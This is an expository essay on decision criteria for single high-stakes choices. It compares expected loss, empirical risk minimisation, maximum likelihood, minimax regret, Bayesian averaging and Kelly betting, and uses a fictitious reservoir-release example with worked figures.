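# Decision objectives for single high-stakes decisions: expected loss, worst-case and constraint-based criteria

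## A single decision under uncertainty: the terms and a worked example

A decision objective, or criterion, is a rule that ranks options by their possible losses. People need one whenever they must act before they know the outcome. The usual objective is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss, which is the average of an option's possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Statistics and machine learning also rely on averages. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the lowest average loss on recorded data, and maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make those data most probable.

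Minimising the average loss seems natural for an insurer or a casino, but less so for a patient deciding on a dangerous operation, or for an engineer who must decide tonight how much water to let out of a dam before a storm. These people choose once, and later results may not make up for a bad one. They could instead minimise the worst possible loss, limit the chance of disaster, or insist on a guarantee that holds for their own case and not only for a population on average. People disagree about whether any of these criteria improves on the average, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by a single choice, a probability and high stakes.

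### Options, states and losses

Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) sets out such problems as a table. Each row is an option, which the decision maker can take or decline. Each column is a state, a way the world may be that determines what each option leads to. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. The decision maker chooses the row but not the column, as an encyclopedia article also called *Decision Theory* points out.

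In Bradley's example, a traveller with an appointment can walk or take the bus. If she walks, she arrives a little late whatever the traffic, which Bradley gives a benefit of −1. If she takes the bus, she arrives early in light traffic (a benefit of 1) and very late in heavy traffic (−2). At even odds the bus has an expected benefit of −0.5, so she should take it. Walking becomes the better choice once the probability of heavy traffic exceeds two in three.

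Suppose a storm is approaching a reservoir above a town. The storm will be calm, severe or extreme, and the operator has four plans: Keep retains all the stored water, Trim releases a little, Halve releases half, and Empty releases all of it. The operator cannot sell water she has released, so releasing it costs money even if the storm is calm. A full reservoir has no room for floodwater, so keeping the water costs a great deal if the storm is extreme. The losses below are in millions, and all the figures are fictitious.

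| Plan | Calm (probability 0.90) | Severe (0.09) | Extreme (0.01) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 20 | 1000 | 11.8 |
| Trim | 5 | 8 | 500 | 10.22 |
| Halve | 12 | 15 | 55 | 12.7 |
| Empty | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The last column follows from the definition. With $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $L(a,s)$ for the loss of option $a$ in that state,

$$EL(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s).$$

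The expected loss for Trim is 0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 500 = 4.5 + 0.72 + 5 = 10.22. This is the lowest of the four, so an operator who minimises expected loss chooses Trim.

Halve, the option she rejects, costs 7 million more than Trim in a calm or severe storm and 445 million less in an extreme one. Choosing Halve over Trim is therefore like buying insurance for a premium of 7 million, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a very large payout. The insurance loses 2.48 million on average, and her objective rules it out for that reason alone, although many sensible people would buy it.

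Each of the remaining plans, including Keep, is best under some other objective, so the twelve losses in the table don't settle the choice until somebody adds an objective. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, makes the same point for engineering decisions in general. He writes the quantity of interest as $f(\xi, x)$, where $x$ is the decision and $\xi$ is what the engineer doesn't know, and he calls the task of making $f$ small "ill-posed" as long as $\xi$ is unsettled. The engineer can use a best guess for $\xi$, average over its possible values, or take the worst of them, and she can either minimise the result or only require that it stay under a threshold. In one of his examples, an electrical substation has twelve components, $x$ is the number of days each component is tested before installation, and $f$ is the number of days by which the substation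 falls short of a one-year lifetime. The wiring diagram doesn't determine whether the engineer should care about the average shortfall or the chance of any shortfall.

Each million in the reservoir table counts equally, so a rise in the loss from 999 to 1000 is as bad as a rise from 0 to 1. Economists often use a utility scale instead, which also reflects the chooser's attitude to risk. On such a scale, the last million before ruin can count far more than the first. The table's units don't include this extra weight, so anyone who thinks the operator should give more weight to catastrophe has to argue for it.

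Expected loss depends on the sizes of the losses, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this kind of dependence with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Two sets of scores can both rank "dry and unencumbered" above "dry with an umbrella" above "wet", yet one favours taking the umbrella (an expected score of 5 against 4) and the other favours leaving it (4.4 against 4). Similarly, in the reservoir example, if Trim's loss in an extreme storm is raised from 500 to 800, all twelve entries stay in the same order, but Trim's expected loss rises to 13.22 and Keep becomes the best plan on average. Judging an extreme storm under Trim to be "terrible, though not as bad as under Keep" is therefore not enough to determine which plan has the lower expected loss.

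The columns also rest on two assumptions. The first is that the decision maker's act does not affect which state occurs, a requirement Bradley traces to the statistician Leonard Savage. The states are therefore kinds of storm, and "the town floods" is not among them, because whether the town floods depends partly on the plan. The second assumption is that the list of states is complete, although it has no column for a cracked spillway. Bradley accepts that any usable table leaves things out, since a decision maker has limited time and limited powers of judgement, and says that a feature belongs in the table if the choice is sensitive to it. That test is hard to apply to high-stakes choices, because a rare state with an enormous loss can change the choice, and people tend to forget to list such states.

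### Where the probabilities come from

Writers define the terms in this field differently, as Bradley warns. He speaks of risk when the decision maker knows the probabilities, uncertainty when she can reach a judgement about them, ignorance when she knows nothing about the states, and ambiguity when she is partly ignorant of the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight reserved "uncertainty" for what nobody can measure, and statisticians use "risk" to mean expected loss. It is safer to ask whether the decision maker has known probabilities, estimated ones or none.

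A fair die has known probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) thought it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find out how often it lands on each face. He thought it equally ridiculous to calculate from first principles how many buildings in a district will burn. Estimating that requires records, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that past buildings resemble the present one. Knight's third case is a manufacturer who wonders whether to enlarge his factory. Too few factories resemble his for a useful tally. He will still form an opinion about his chances, and even about how far to trust that opinion, but he has hardly anything to check either against.

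The reservoir's 0.01 can only be an estimate. Even if it is correct and the operator has records of a hundred independent storms, the chance that they include no extreme storm is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. The best choice is sensitive to the probability of an extreme storm. If the probability of a severe storm stays at 0.09 and the calm probability absorbs any change in the extreme one, Trim has the lowest expected loss only when the extreme probability is between about 0.7% and 1.5%. Keep is best below that range, and Halve is best above it. The operator can't distinguish 0.7% from 1.5% with records of only a hundred storms.

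Knight held that the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty has no bearing on conduct ["when an individual instance only is at issue"]. He thought that a person who faces one case turns his opinion into a fraction and then feels towards it as he would towards any other probability. This seems partly right. The 0.01 enters the operator's sum in the same way whether it comes from a die, a rain gauge or a hunch. But a probability estimated from a short record can be wrong in a way that the probability for a fair die can't, so she may reasonably want a plan that still does tolerably well if the figure is wrong. If she has no probabilities at all, she can't compute an expected loss and has to use objectives that depend only on the losses.

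### Three meanings of "repeated"

Averages are easiest to understand over many trials, so defenders of expected loss often begin by imagining that the decision repeats. They may mean quite different things by "repeats."

In the simplest case, the same operator faces the same choice again, with the same dam and the same table. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He was counting on the law of large numbers, which makes it very likely that the average of many independent bets comes out close to its expected value. Samuelson thought this a fallacy, and noted among other things that the largest possible loss had grown from $100 to $10,000. Both men were talking about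 identical bets made by one person with the same money. An operator could reason this way about a long series of calm storms. But after an extreme storm under Keep, with a bill for 1000 million, she may not face the choice again on the same terms.

A life also contains many different choices, most of which come up once or twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions careers, marriages and where to live, and doubts that facts about endlessly repeated gambles bear on them. Knight had an answer to part of this. He wrote that if a gambler knows the odds, it makes no difference whether he places all his wagers in one kind of game or each in a different game, because the laws of probability hold either way. So a choice can be unique in kind and still belong to a long series. The storm is one item in the operator's career, alongside pump replacements and supply contracts, but the difficulty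 is that none of the other items comes near 500 million.

A single rule can also cover many people. Knight's champagne maker loses a steady proportion of his bottles to bursting and treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. Knight says fire insurance does the same for buildings by grouping the cases of many owners. The bottles and the buildings are statistically alike, but the champagne maker owns all the bottles. The owner of a burnt house doesn't own the other houses, so a steady average loss doesn't help him unless he is insured. Samuelson made a related point about shipping. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses, and the danger to each of the company's owners is reduced by having more owners share it.

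A ministry that orders Trim for a thousand reservoirs, each with its own independent storm, should expect about ten extreme storms, and its average loss will probably be near 10.22 million per reservoir. The ten towns below those dams lose 500 million each, unless the other 990 help to pay. Royset's notation covers both the ministry and the single operator. The unknown $\xi$ may be one fact that nobody has yet learned, such as tomorrow's demand for a product, or something that varies from case to case, such as the many inputs that a neural network has to handle. The formula for the average is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether anyone will actually incur the average loss.

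### What makes the stakes high

A decision is high-stakes when one of its possible losses is irreversible, or is large compared with everything else the decision maker will face. A loss is irreversible when nothing the decision maker later does or gains makes up for it, as with death. (The reservoir table records only money, so if people die in the extreme storm, someone has already assigned a monetary value to their deaths.) A large loss need not be irreversible, since a company may spend thirty years paying off a debt and recover fully.

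How large a loss is depends on who bears it. A national treasury that pays several bills of 500 million every year can treat the storm as one more of them, but for a district water company with an income of 40 million a year, the same storm is far larger than any other loss, past or future. Knight recognized this too, and found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as absolutely isolated, except when a decision put the person's whole fortune or life at stake. He thought that one's attitude to a decision should be affected by how often choices of similar magnitude are likely to recur in a lifetime, as well as by the probability of success.

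Whether a decision is high-stakes does not depend on the probability of disaster. The stakes are just as high when the disaster has one chance in a hundred as when it has one in two, and the objectives differ in how far a low probability offsets a large loss. Whether a decision is high-stakes is also separate from whether it is made only once. A traveller who tries an unfamiliar fruit at a market she will never revisit makes a single choice with almost nothing at stake. A surgeon may perform the same dangerous operation every week, while each patient undergoes it once.

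The reservoir operator is in the same position as the patient. If she chooses Trim, she will lose 5 million, 8 million or 500 million, depending on which storm comes. Her expected loss of 10.22 million is an average over all three storms, and none of them would cause that loss.

In a Lowell lecture, *MS 472* (1903), the philosopher Charles Peirce considered a passenger in the same situation, a lady afraid to board a steamer. He wrote that it is a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands brings a passenger serious harm. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the doctrine of chances teaches what is wise in an individual case, since the doctrine covers only what will happen in the long run, by which he meant an endless one. If the chances teach her nothing about her own voyage, it is hard to see why the argument is a good one. Wesley Salmon, another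 philosopher, took up Peirce's problem in *The short run* (1955) and found that it had received surprisingly little attention, although without a solution nobody could say why knowledge of probabilities should count in practical decisions at all. The operator has the same problem. She has her probabilities and expected losses, but she faces only one storm, and it is not obvious why an average over storms that never happen should guide her.

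## Empirical risk minimisation and maximum likelihood

The reservoir table listed the probabilities, but a real operator would have to estimate them from past storms. The usual method is to choose the action that would have done best on average across the recorded storms. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which this method succeeds, and those conditions matter a good deal to someone who faces a single storm.

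### Choosing by the average on record

Suppose $h$ is a rule for acting or predicting, $Z$ is a future case, and $\ell(h;Z)$ is the loss from using the rule in that case. The rule's expected loss, or risk, is

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(h;Z)].$$

Nobody can compute $R(h)$ without knowing the probabilities of the cases. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) replaces it with the empirical risk, the average loss over $n$ recorded cases $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

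$$\hat R_n(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h;z_i),$$

and selects the rule for which this average is smallest.

In the reservoir example, the rules are the four plans and the cases are storms. If the record contains 90 calm storms, nine severe and one extreme, matching the proportions in the earlier table, each plan's average loss over the record equals its expected loss in that table, and ERM selects Trim.

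Maximum likelihood looks like a different method, since it fits a model and doesn't choose an action. But it is ERM with a particular loss, as Vapnik explains in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999). Suppose the model gives case $z$ the probability $p_\theta(z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Let the loss be $-\ln p_\theta(z)$, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The empirical risk is then

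$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(z_i)=-\frac{1}{n}\ln\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(z_i).$$

The product on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the whole record under the model if the cases are independent. The logarithm increases with the product and the minus sign reverses the order, so the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss also maximises the likelihood. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is also ERM, with squared error as the loss.

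With three kinds of storm, maximum likelihood sets the probability of each kind equal to its recorded frequency, here 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The operator must still weight the losses by these probabilities, which leads her to choose Trim. If she acted only on the most probable state, she would assume a calm storm and choose Keep, which has no loss in that state. Maximum likelihood selects a set of probabilities rather than a single storm, so her expected loss still includes the 1% chance of an extreme storm.

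However, logarithmic loss differs from the operator's own loss. A model that assigns probabilities of 2% to an extreme storm and 89% to calm conditions has an average logarithmic loss of 0.361 on this record, against 0.358 for the best fit. These losses differ by less than 1%, yet the operator would choose Halve under the 2% model and Trim under the best fit. Fitting by logarithmic loss therefore only weakly constrains the probability of an extreme storm, to which her decision is most sensitive.

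If the model is wrong, more data may not help. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) cites Halbert White's 1982 result that, as data accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate of an incorrect model converges to the parameter that minimises the Kullback–Leibler criterion, and so gives the lowest expected logarithmic loss the model can reach. With enough data, an engineer who fits a bell curve to flood heights will get the bell curve that best fits floods in general, but it may still be badly wrong about the highest ones.

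### What ERM guarantees

The guarantees for ERM assume that the recorded cases and the future ones are independent draws from one distribution. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, give the standard form. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules under consideration, $h_n$ the rule selected from $n$ records, $\varepsilon$ a tolerance and $\delta$ a small probability. The aim is

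$$P\Big\{R(h_n)\le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R(h)+\varepsilon\Big\}\ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the record, the selected rule's average loss on future cases is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average attainable in $\mathcal{H}$. The $\delta$ allows for the possibility, which Holland and Tanabe note is always present, that a very unlucky record misleads.

The guarantee also covers only the rules in $\mathcal{H}$. If releasing a third of the water would be better than any of the four plans, the operator won't discover this by comparing the four, however many storms she has on record. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls this shortfall "approximation error" and the shortfall from a limited record "estimation error".

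ERM picks the rule with the lowest recorded loss, and if there are many rules, some will have a low recorded loss by luck. Accuracy about one rule chosen in advance is therefore not enough. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* states that ERM approaches the best attainable risk if and only if the recorded average approaches the true average for all the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ at once. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this condition as a guarantee that large samples are probably representative. Given such a guarantee, the rule with the lowest recorded loss probably has close to the lowest true risk.

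Whether the condition holds depends on how varied the rules are. For yes-or-no classification, the usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. For rules that separate points in a plane with a straight line, it is three. Vapnik shows that, with probability $1-\eta$, the true error rate of every rule in the set is below its recorded error rate plus

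$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d)+1)-\ln\eta}{n}}.$$

With $d=3$ and $\eta=0.05$, this margin is about 0.43 for a hundred cases and 0.06 for ten thousand. For small samples, Vapnik recommends minimising the recorded error and the margin together, which favours simpler sets of rules.

The difficulty with the reservoir is that one rare loss dominates the averages, not that there are too many plans, since there are only four. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in an average of bounded quantities, and Keep's loss lies between 0 and 1000 million. After a hundred storms, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that Keep's recorded average is within about 136 million of its true average. This figure is cautious because it must hold for every distribution on that range. Under the probabilities in the table, the standard error is about 10 million, still several times the 1.58 million gap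 between Keep and Trim. The operator would need about ten thousand storms to reduce the standard error to 1 million.

Vapnik shows that no such bound is available for losses with no upper limit without further information, such as how often very large losses occur. Logarithmic loss, for example, has no upper limit. If the record contains no extreme storm, maximum likelihood gives an extreme storm a probability of zero, and the model's loss is infinite when one occurs.

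### An accurate average and a single loss

An operator who uses ERM for a single decision may make a wrong estimate and so pick a plan that doesn't have the lowest expected loss. A longer record helps with the estimate. But even if she picks the right plan, the loss she suffers will not be its expected loss, however long the record is.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) distinguishes expected loss from actual loss. Learning theorists use laws of large numbers to deal with finite training data, but Varshney points out that a system in use also meets only a finite number of cases. He calls the average loss on those cases the operational risk. If the cases are few, it may be much larger than the true risk, even for a rule that minimises the true risk.

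The reservoir figures support his point. Under Trim, an extreme storm costs 500 million, about 49 times the expected loss of 10.22 million. Over ten storms, there is a 10% chance of at least one extreme storm, which would bring the average loss to at least 54 million per storm. Over ten thousand independent storms, the average will usually be within about a million of the expected loss.

But in a single storm under Trim, the operator also has a 99% chance of losing less than the expected 10.22 million. Having few cases makes it harder to predict whether the outcome will be better or worse than expected, so an argument against averages also needs the premise that a bad surprise should count for more than its size and probability imply. Varshney partly supplies this premise by defining safety in terms of outcomes severe enough to count as harm, and by asking engineers to reduce uncertainty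 about such outcomes as well as the expected harm from them.

Varshney then divides applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In these applications, errors do serious harm, the training data may not represent the people whom the system will assess, and the system often makes only a few predictions. Type B includes choosing the compression level for a video stream or the top story on a news site. Errors in type B do little harm, and developers can train on billions of data points and measure average performance over millions of clicks. Varshney considers risk minimisation sufficient for type B but not for type A. If doctors use a diagnostic model on only a few patients, he says, the maximum error matters more than the average. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), an expanded version of his argument, concludes that ERM is "not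 always a sufficient objective".

The features that Varshney groups together can occur separately. A bank that uses one model on a million loan applicants has a quite predictable average loss, but each applicant, like the surgeon's patient, faces a single decision. Varshney notes that the applicant, the lender and society would want different loss functions.

Having only a handful of patients does not by itself justify replacing the mean with the maximum either. Holland and Tanabe agree that the mean is only one property of a loss distribution that people might choose to control, and list the median and variance among the alternatives. But they point out that the worst case can be meaningless. Any guess at a normally distributed quantity has an unbounded worst-case squared error, so the worst case cannot distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

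### What a hundred storms can show

We can calculate the effect of a wrong estimate for the reservoir. Suppose the true probabilities are those in the original table, and the operator has records of a hundred independent storms, nine of them severe. Each of the other 91 was calm or extreme, with about a 1.1% chance of being extreme. She uses the recorded frequencies as her probabilities and chooses the plan with the lowest resulting average. The averages below are in millions.

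| Extreme storms on record | Chance of such a record | Keep | Trim | Halve | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1.8 | 5.27 | 12.27 | Keep |
| One | 37% | 11.8 | 10.22 | 12.7 | Trim |
| Two or more | 26% | 21.8 or more | 15.17 or more | 13.13 or more | Halve |

(A record with more than 41 extreme storms would select Empty, but the chance of that is negligible.)

The operator therefore misses the plan with the lowest expected loss in about 63% of cases. These mistakes are small in terms of expected loss. Keep's true expected loss is 1.58 million above Trim's and Halve's is 2.48 million above it, so choosing from the record rather than from the true probabilities raises her expected loss by about 1.2 million on average. This is a reasonable defence of ERM, since she is most likely to be misled by the record when the plans are close in expected loss.

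But the plans' losses differ greatly in an extreme storm, and how much she could lose depends on whether the last hundred storms included none, one or several extreme ones. If there were none, she chooses the plan that does worst in an extreme storm.

### Acting as if the estimate were true

If the record contains no extreme storms, the operator treats them as impossible, although a hundred storms could never show that. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski (2021) calls this practice as-if optimisation, which means choosing the action that would be best if an estimate of the truth were correct. He counts ERM as one form of it. Manski recounts that the economist Trygve Haavelmo questioned such an approach in 1944, writing that the "seemingly logical" procedure of first estimating a distribution and then deriving a prediction from it might not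 be very efficient.

People usually defend as-if optimisation by proving that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows. Manski replies that such proofs don't show that the resulting decisions are good at the sample size somebody actually has. He follows the statistician Abraham Wald in judging the whole procedure that leads from data to action. For each possible truth, one works out the procedure's expected performance, averaged over the records that might turn up, and subtracts it from the best expected performance possible under that truth. The difference is the procedure's expected regret, and Manski prefers procedures for which the largest such difference is small. (The possible truths here are sets of probabilities. The same idea applied to individual storms gives a different criterion.)

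His main example is a clinician who can either monitor a patient or treat her aggressively. Treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects. On a scale where monitoring is worth 1 to a healthy patient and 0 to an ill one, treatment is worth $u$ to either, so it is the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds $1-u$. Suppose the clinician has seen one comparable patient and acts as if everyone will turn out the same way. If $u$ is 0.5, this procedure has a maximum regret of 1/16, much lower than the 1/2 from ignoring the earlier patient and always making the same choice. But if $u$ is 0.9, so that treatment is nearly harmless, the clinician does better to ignore that single observation and always treat, which has a maximum regret of 0.1 rather than about 0.2.

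The same test can be run on the reservoir by holding the probability of a severe storm, and its frequency on record, at 9% and varying the true probability of an extreme storm. The maximum regret of the plug-in procedure is then about 1.9 million, reached when the true probability is near 2.5%. At that probability, about 8% of records contain no extreme storm and lead the operator to Keep, which has an expected loss of 26.8 million against 13.3 million for Halve. A more cautious procedure would select Trim after a record with no extreme storms and Halve after any other. If extreme storms never happen, this procedure always selects Trim, whose expected loss is 3.47 million higher than Keep's, so its maximum regret is larger than the plug-in procedure's. By Manski's standard, then, the plug-in procedure does fairly well here. Manski objects to people using such procedures without checking them,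 but doesn't claim that they always fail.

Maximum regret in this form still compares expected losses, so Keep's loss of 1000 million enters only after it is multiplied by its probability. Manski's proposal therefore addresses the danger of trusting an estimate, but not the difference between an expected loss and the loss from one storm.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski extends his criticism to scientists who choose one hypothesis from several that fit the data equally well. He asks whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions, and says he knows of no philosopher of science who has addressed the question. The reservoir example has a similar problem if the climate is changing, because a hundred old storms may be consistent with several accounts of the next one, and a longer record of the old climate wouldn't settle which is right.

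### Averaging over the estimate

A Bayesian has a ready reply to Manski's criticism. The error in as-if optimisation comes from putting a single estimate into the expected loss, so the remedy is to average over the estimates too. She begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the unknown parameter $\theta$ was before she saw the data. She updates it on the record to get a posterior $\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})$, and chooses the option $a$ that minimises

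$$\int EL(a;\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta,$$

where $EL(a;\theta)$ is the expected loss of the option if the parameter has the value $\theta$.

Suppose the operator's record contains no extreme storm, and she began by treating every possible value of the extreme-storm probability as equally plausible. Her posterior mean for that probability is about 0.98%, whereas the plug-in estimate is zero. She still minimises expected loss, but she now chooses Trim and avoids the plug-in error that led to Keep.

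Her answer depends on the prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near the ends of the range. After the same record, it gives an average of about 0.5%, and the best plan is Keep again. With ten thousand storms, the two priors would give almost the same figure, but with a hundred, the choice between them changes the best plan. Manski accepts averaging over a subjective distribution only if the decision maker has a credible basis for it. A Bayesian could answer that the operator knows something about the catchment, the climate and other dams nearby, so she needn't rely on either general-purpose prior. That seems right, but the dispute is then about how good that knowledge is.

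Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose averaging over quantities that data can estimate and using the worst case for quantities that data can only bound. In their example, a planner must decide whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, using fourteen randomised trials of training programmes in various countries. The trials yield only bounds on the effect for this population. A plug-in rule computes those bounds as if the trial estimates were exact, whereas their rule averages over plausible values of the trial effects. The two rules give different recommendations for some groups.

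The difference arises because the bounds depend on whichever trial gives the highest or lowest limit, and the average of a maximum is generally not the maximum of the averages. Christensen and colleagues prove that any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples is suboptimal under their criterion, and this can include plug-in rules. Their criterion averages over the quantities that data can estimate, so the proof need not persuade someone who would judge those quantities by the worst case as well. They don't average over quantities that data can only bound, because the choice of prior would then affect the decision however large the sample became.

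In the reservoir example, a plan's expected loss changes in proportion to the probability of an extreme storm, so the choice of plan depends only on the posterior average of that probability. An operator who is certain that the probability is 0.98% will choose the same plan as one who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% but averages to 0.98%. The Bayesian method corrects the estimate but adds no safety margin for uncertainty about it.

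## The long-run argument for averaging

Even if the operator's probabilities are exactly right, she needs a reason to rank her plans by an average when she will face only one storm. The most familiar reason is that averaging pays in the long run. The argument goes like this:

1. If someone makes the same choice often enough, the average loss from each option comes very close to its expected loss.
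2. The option with the lowest expected loss therefore costs the least over the whole series.
3. Someone who makes the choice only once should choose as she would in a long series.

The operator should therefore choose Trim. People rarely spell this reasoning out, according to *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a philosophy blog post that tries to state it more carefully.

### How long the long run is

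The claim about averages rests on the law of large numbers. Suppose the losses in successive storms are independent and have the same distribution, with expected loss $\mu$, and let $\bar L_n$ be the average loss over $n$ storms. Then for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, however small,

$$P\big(|\bar L_n-\mu|>\varepsilon\big)\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

This is a theorem, so a critic can only dispute whether real storms meet its conditions and how many storms it takes for the average to settle. The limit alone doesn't give that number. In the blog post's example, someone picks the worst option in the first $10^{100}$ decisions and the best one ever after, and her long-run average equals that of someone who always picks the best. But according to the post, averages usually settle early. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with a probability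 of about 0.97.

Extreme storms are much rarer than heads, so the reservoir averages settle much more slowly. Trim costs 7 million less than Halve in a calm or severe storm and 445 million more in an extreme one. Over $n$ storms, Trim costs less in total only if fewer than $7n/452$ of them are extreme.

| Number of storms | Extreme storms that make Trim cost more than Halve | Chance that Trim costs less in total |
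|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 2 or more | 74% |
| 500 | 8 or more | 87% |
| 1,300 | 21 or more | 98% |

As the number of storms grows, Trim at first becomes less likely to come out ahead. In any series of up to 64 storms, a single extreme storm wipes out everything Trim has saved, and each additional storm could be an extreme one. An operator who cares only about which plan will probably cost less therefore has a better reason to choose Trim for one storm than for fifty.

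Trim's lower average loss does lead to a smaller total loss in the long run. Over $n$ storms, its expected saving over Halve is $2.48n$ million, while the standard deviation of the saving is about $45\sqrt n$ million. By the normal approximation, the expected saving reaches two standard deviations after roughly 1,300 storms, and Trim's advantage is reliable only from then on. At one such storm a year, that would take about 1,300 years, and the dam, the town and the climate would all have to stay the same throughout.

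Another problem is that the law concerns the average loss per storm, but the operator has to pay the total. Trim's loss in one storm has a standard deviation of about 49 million. The average settles as storms accumulate, but the standard deviation of the total rises to about 490 million over a hundred storms and 4,900 million over ten thousand. A commenter on the blog post raised this difficulty, and the post's author replied that the total still tends to be close to its expected value. That is fair in relative terms, since 4,900 million is about 5% of the 102,200 million that ten thousand storms should cost under Trim, but an operator whose losses exceed the expected total still has to find the extra money.

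### Series that end early

The table applies only if the water company can pay for every extreme storm and carry on. Suppose instead that a loss of 500 million would bankrupt it. Under Trim, the company would reach its 1,300th storm only if none of the storms were extreme, a chance of about two in a million. It would almost certainly go bankrupt before reaching the long run that favours Trim.

In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878, reprinted in *Chance, Love and Logic*), Peirce thought that everyone was in this position. He claimed that any gambler who plays long enough will be ruined, and that an insurance company must also eventually meet losses that bring it to a stop. This is too strong. Samuelson wrote that a casino can never rule out a ruinous run of bad luck, but can make the probability small. For example, a house that starts with a hundred units and wins each one-unit, even-money bet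 with probability 0.51 has a 98% chance of never going broke, because each bet is small beside its reserve.

With larger stakes, maximising the average can lead to ruin. The blog post describes a gambler who has £1 and may bet all his money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads returns three times his stake, and tails loses it. Staking everything multiplies his expected wealth by 1.5 at each toss, so he always does this if he maximises his expected wealth in pounds. After twenty tosses, his expected wealth is about £3,325, but this average comes from a roughly one-in-a-million chance of having £3.5 billion. Otherwise he has nothing. If he continues, he is practically certain to lose everything.

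The law of large numbers doesn't apply here, because the sums at stake depend on earlier results and the first tails ends the series. The argument for averaging therefore also requires that no loss prevent the decision maker from continuing on the same terms.

A gambler who can choose the size of his stake has a way out. In 1956, John Kelly showed how to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of his wealth on each toss of the tripling coin, heads multiplies his wealth by $1+2f$ and tails by $1-f$. His long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors,

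$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+2f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=1/4$. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, a gambler who follows this rule has about 361 times his original money. If he stakes more than half each time, his wealth almost surely dwindles towards zero, even though its expected value keeps rising.

Kelly's rule still takes an average, but of the logarithm of wealth. This logarithm falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so the rule forbids any stake that could lose everything. In the reservoir example, the choice under the rule depends on the owner's wealth. A company worth between 500 million and about 845 million should choose Halve, while one worth 900 million should choose Trim.

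Some writers concluded that anyone who plays for long enough should maximise the growth rate. Samuelson (1971) rejected that conclusion in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that someone who maximises the average logarithm will beat him with odds that approach certainty as the number of plays grows. But he denied that he should therefore bet the same way, because he had his own tastes for risk. In the tripling coin example, a gambler who values every pound equally gets a higher expected value from staking everything than from Kelly's rule after any number of tosses, even though Kelly's rule almost always leaves more money over a long series.

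Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule as a practical method but agrees that it can go badly wrong. In his simulation, an investor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Over a thousand runs, the median final wealth was 17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum, but the worst ended with 18. Staking half of what Kelly's rule recommends raised the worst result to 145 and lowered the median to 8,043. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that Kelly's rule can take a very long time to prove superior when the risks are large, as in many business ventures.

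### From many draws to one

Even if nothing interrupts the series and the averages settle, the argument still has to show what the series implies for a single choice. Peirce illustrated this difficulty in *The Doctrine of Chances* with a man who must draw a card from one of two packs. One contains twenty-five red cards and a black one, and the other contains twenty-five black cards and a red one. A red card takes him to eternal felicity and a black one to everlasting woe. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should prefer the mostly red pack, although he can never repeat the draw.

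Yet Peirce held that probability is how often a kind of inference turns out true when people repeat it indefinitely, so it has no meaning for a single case considered in itself. If the man chooses the red pack and draws the black card, he can say that he followed reason, but Peirce thought this would only show that his reason was worthless. The man also cannot appeal to all the other risks in his life, because there are finitely many of them and even taken together they might turn out badly.

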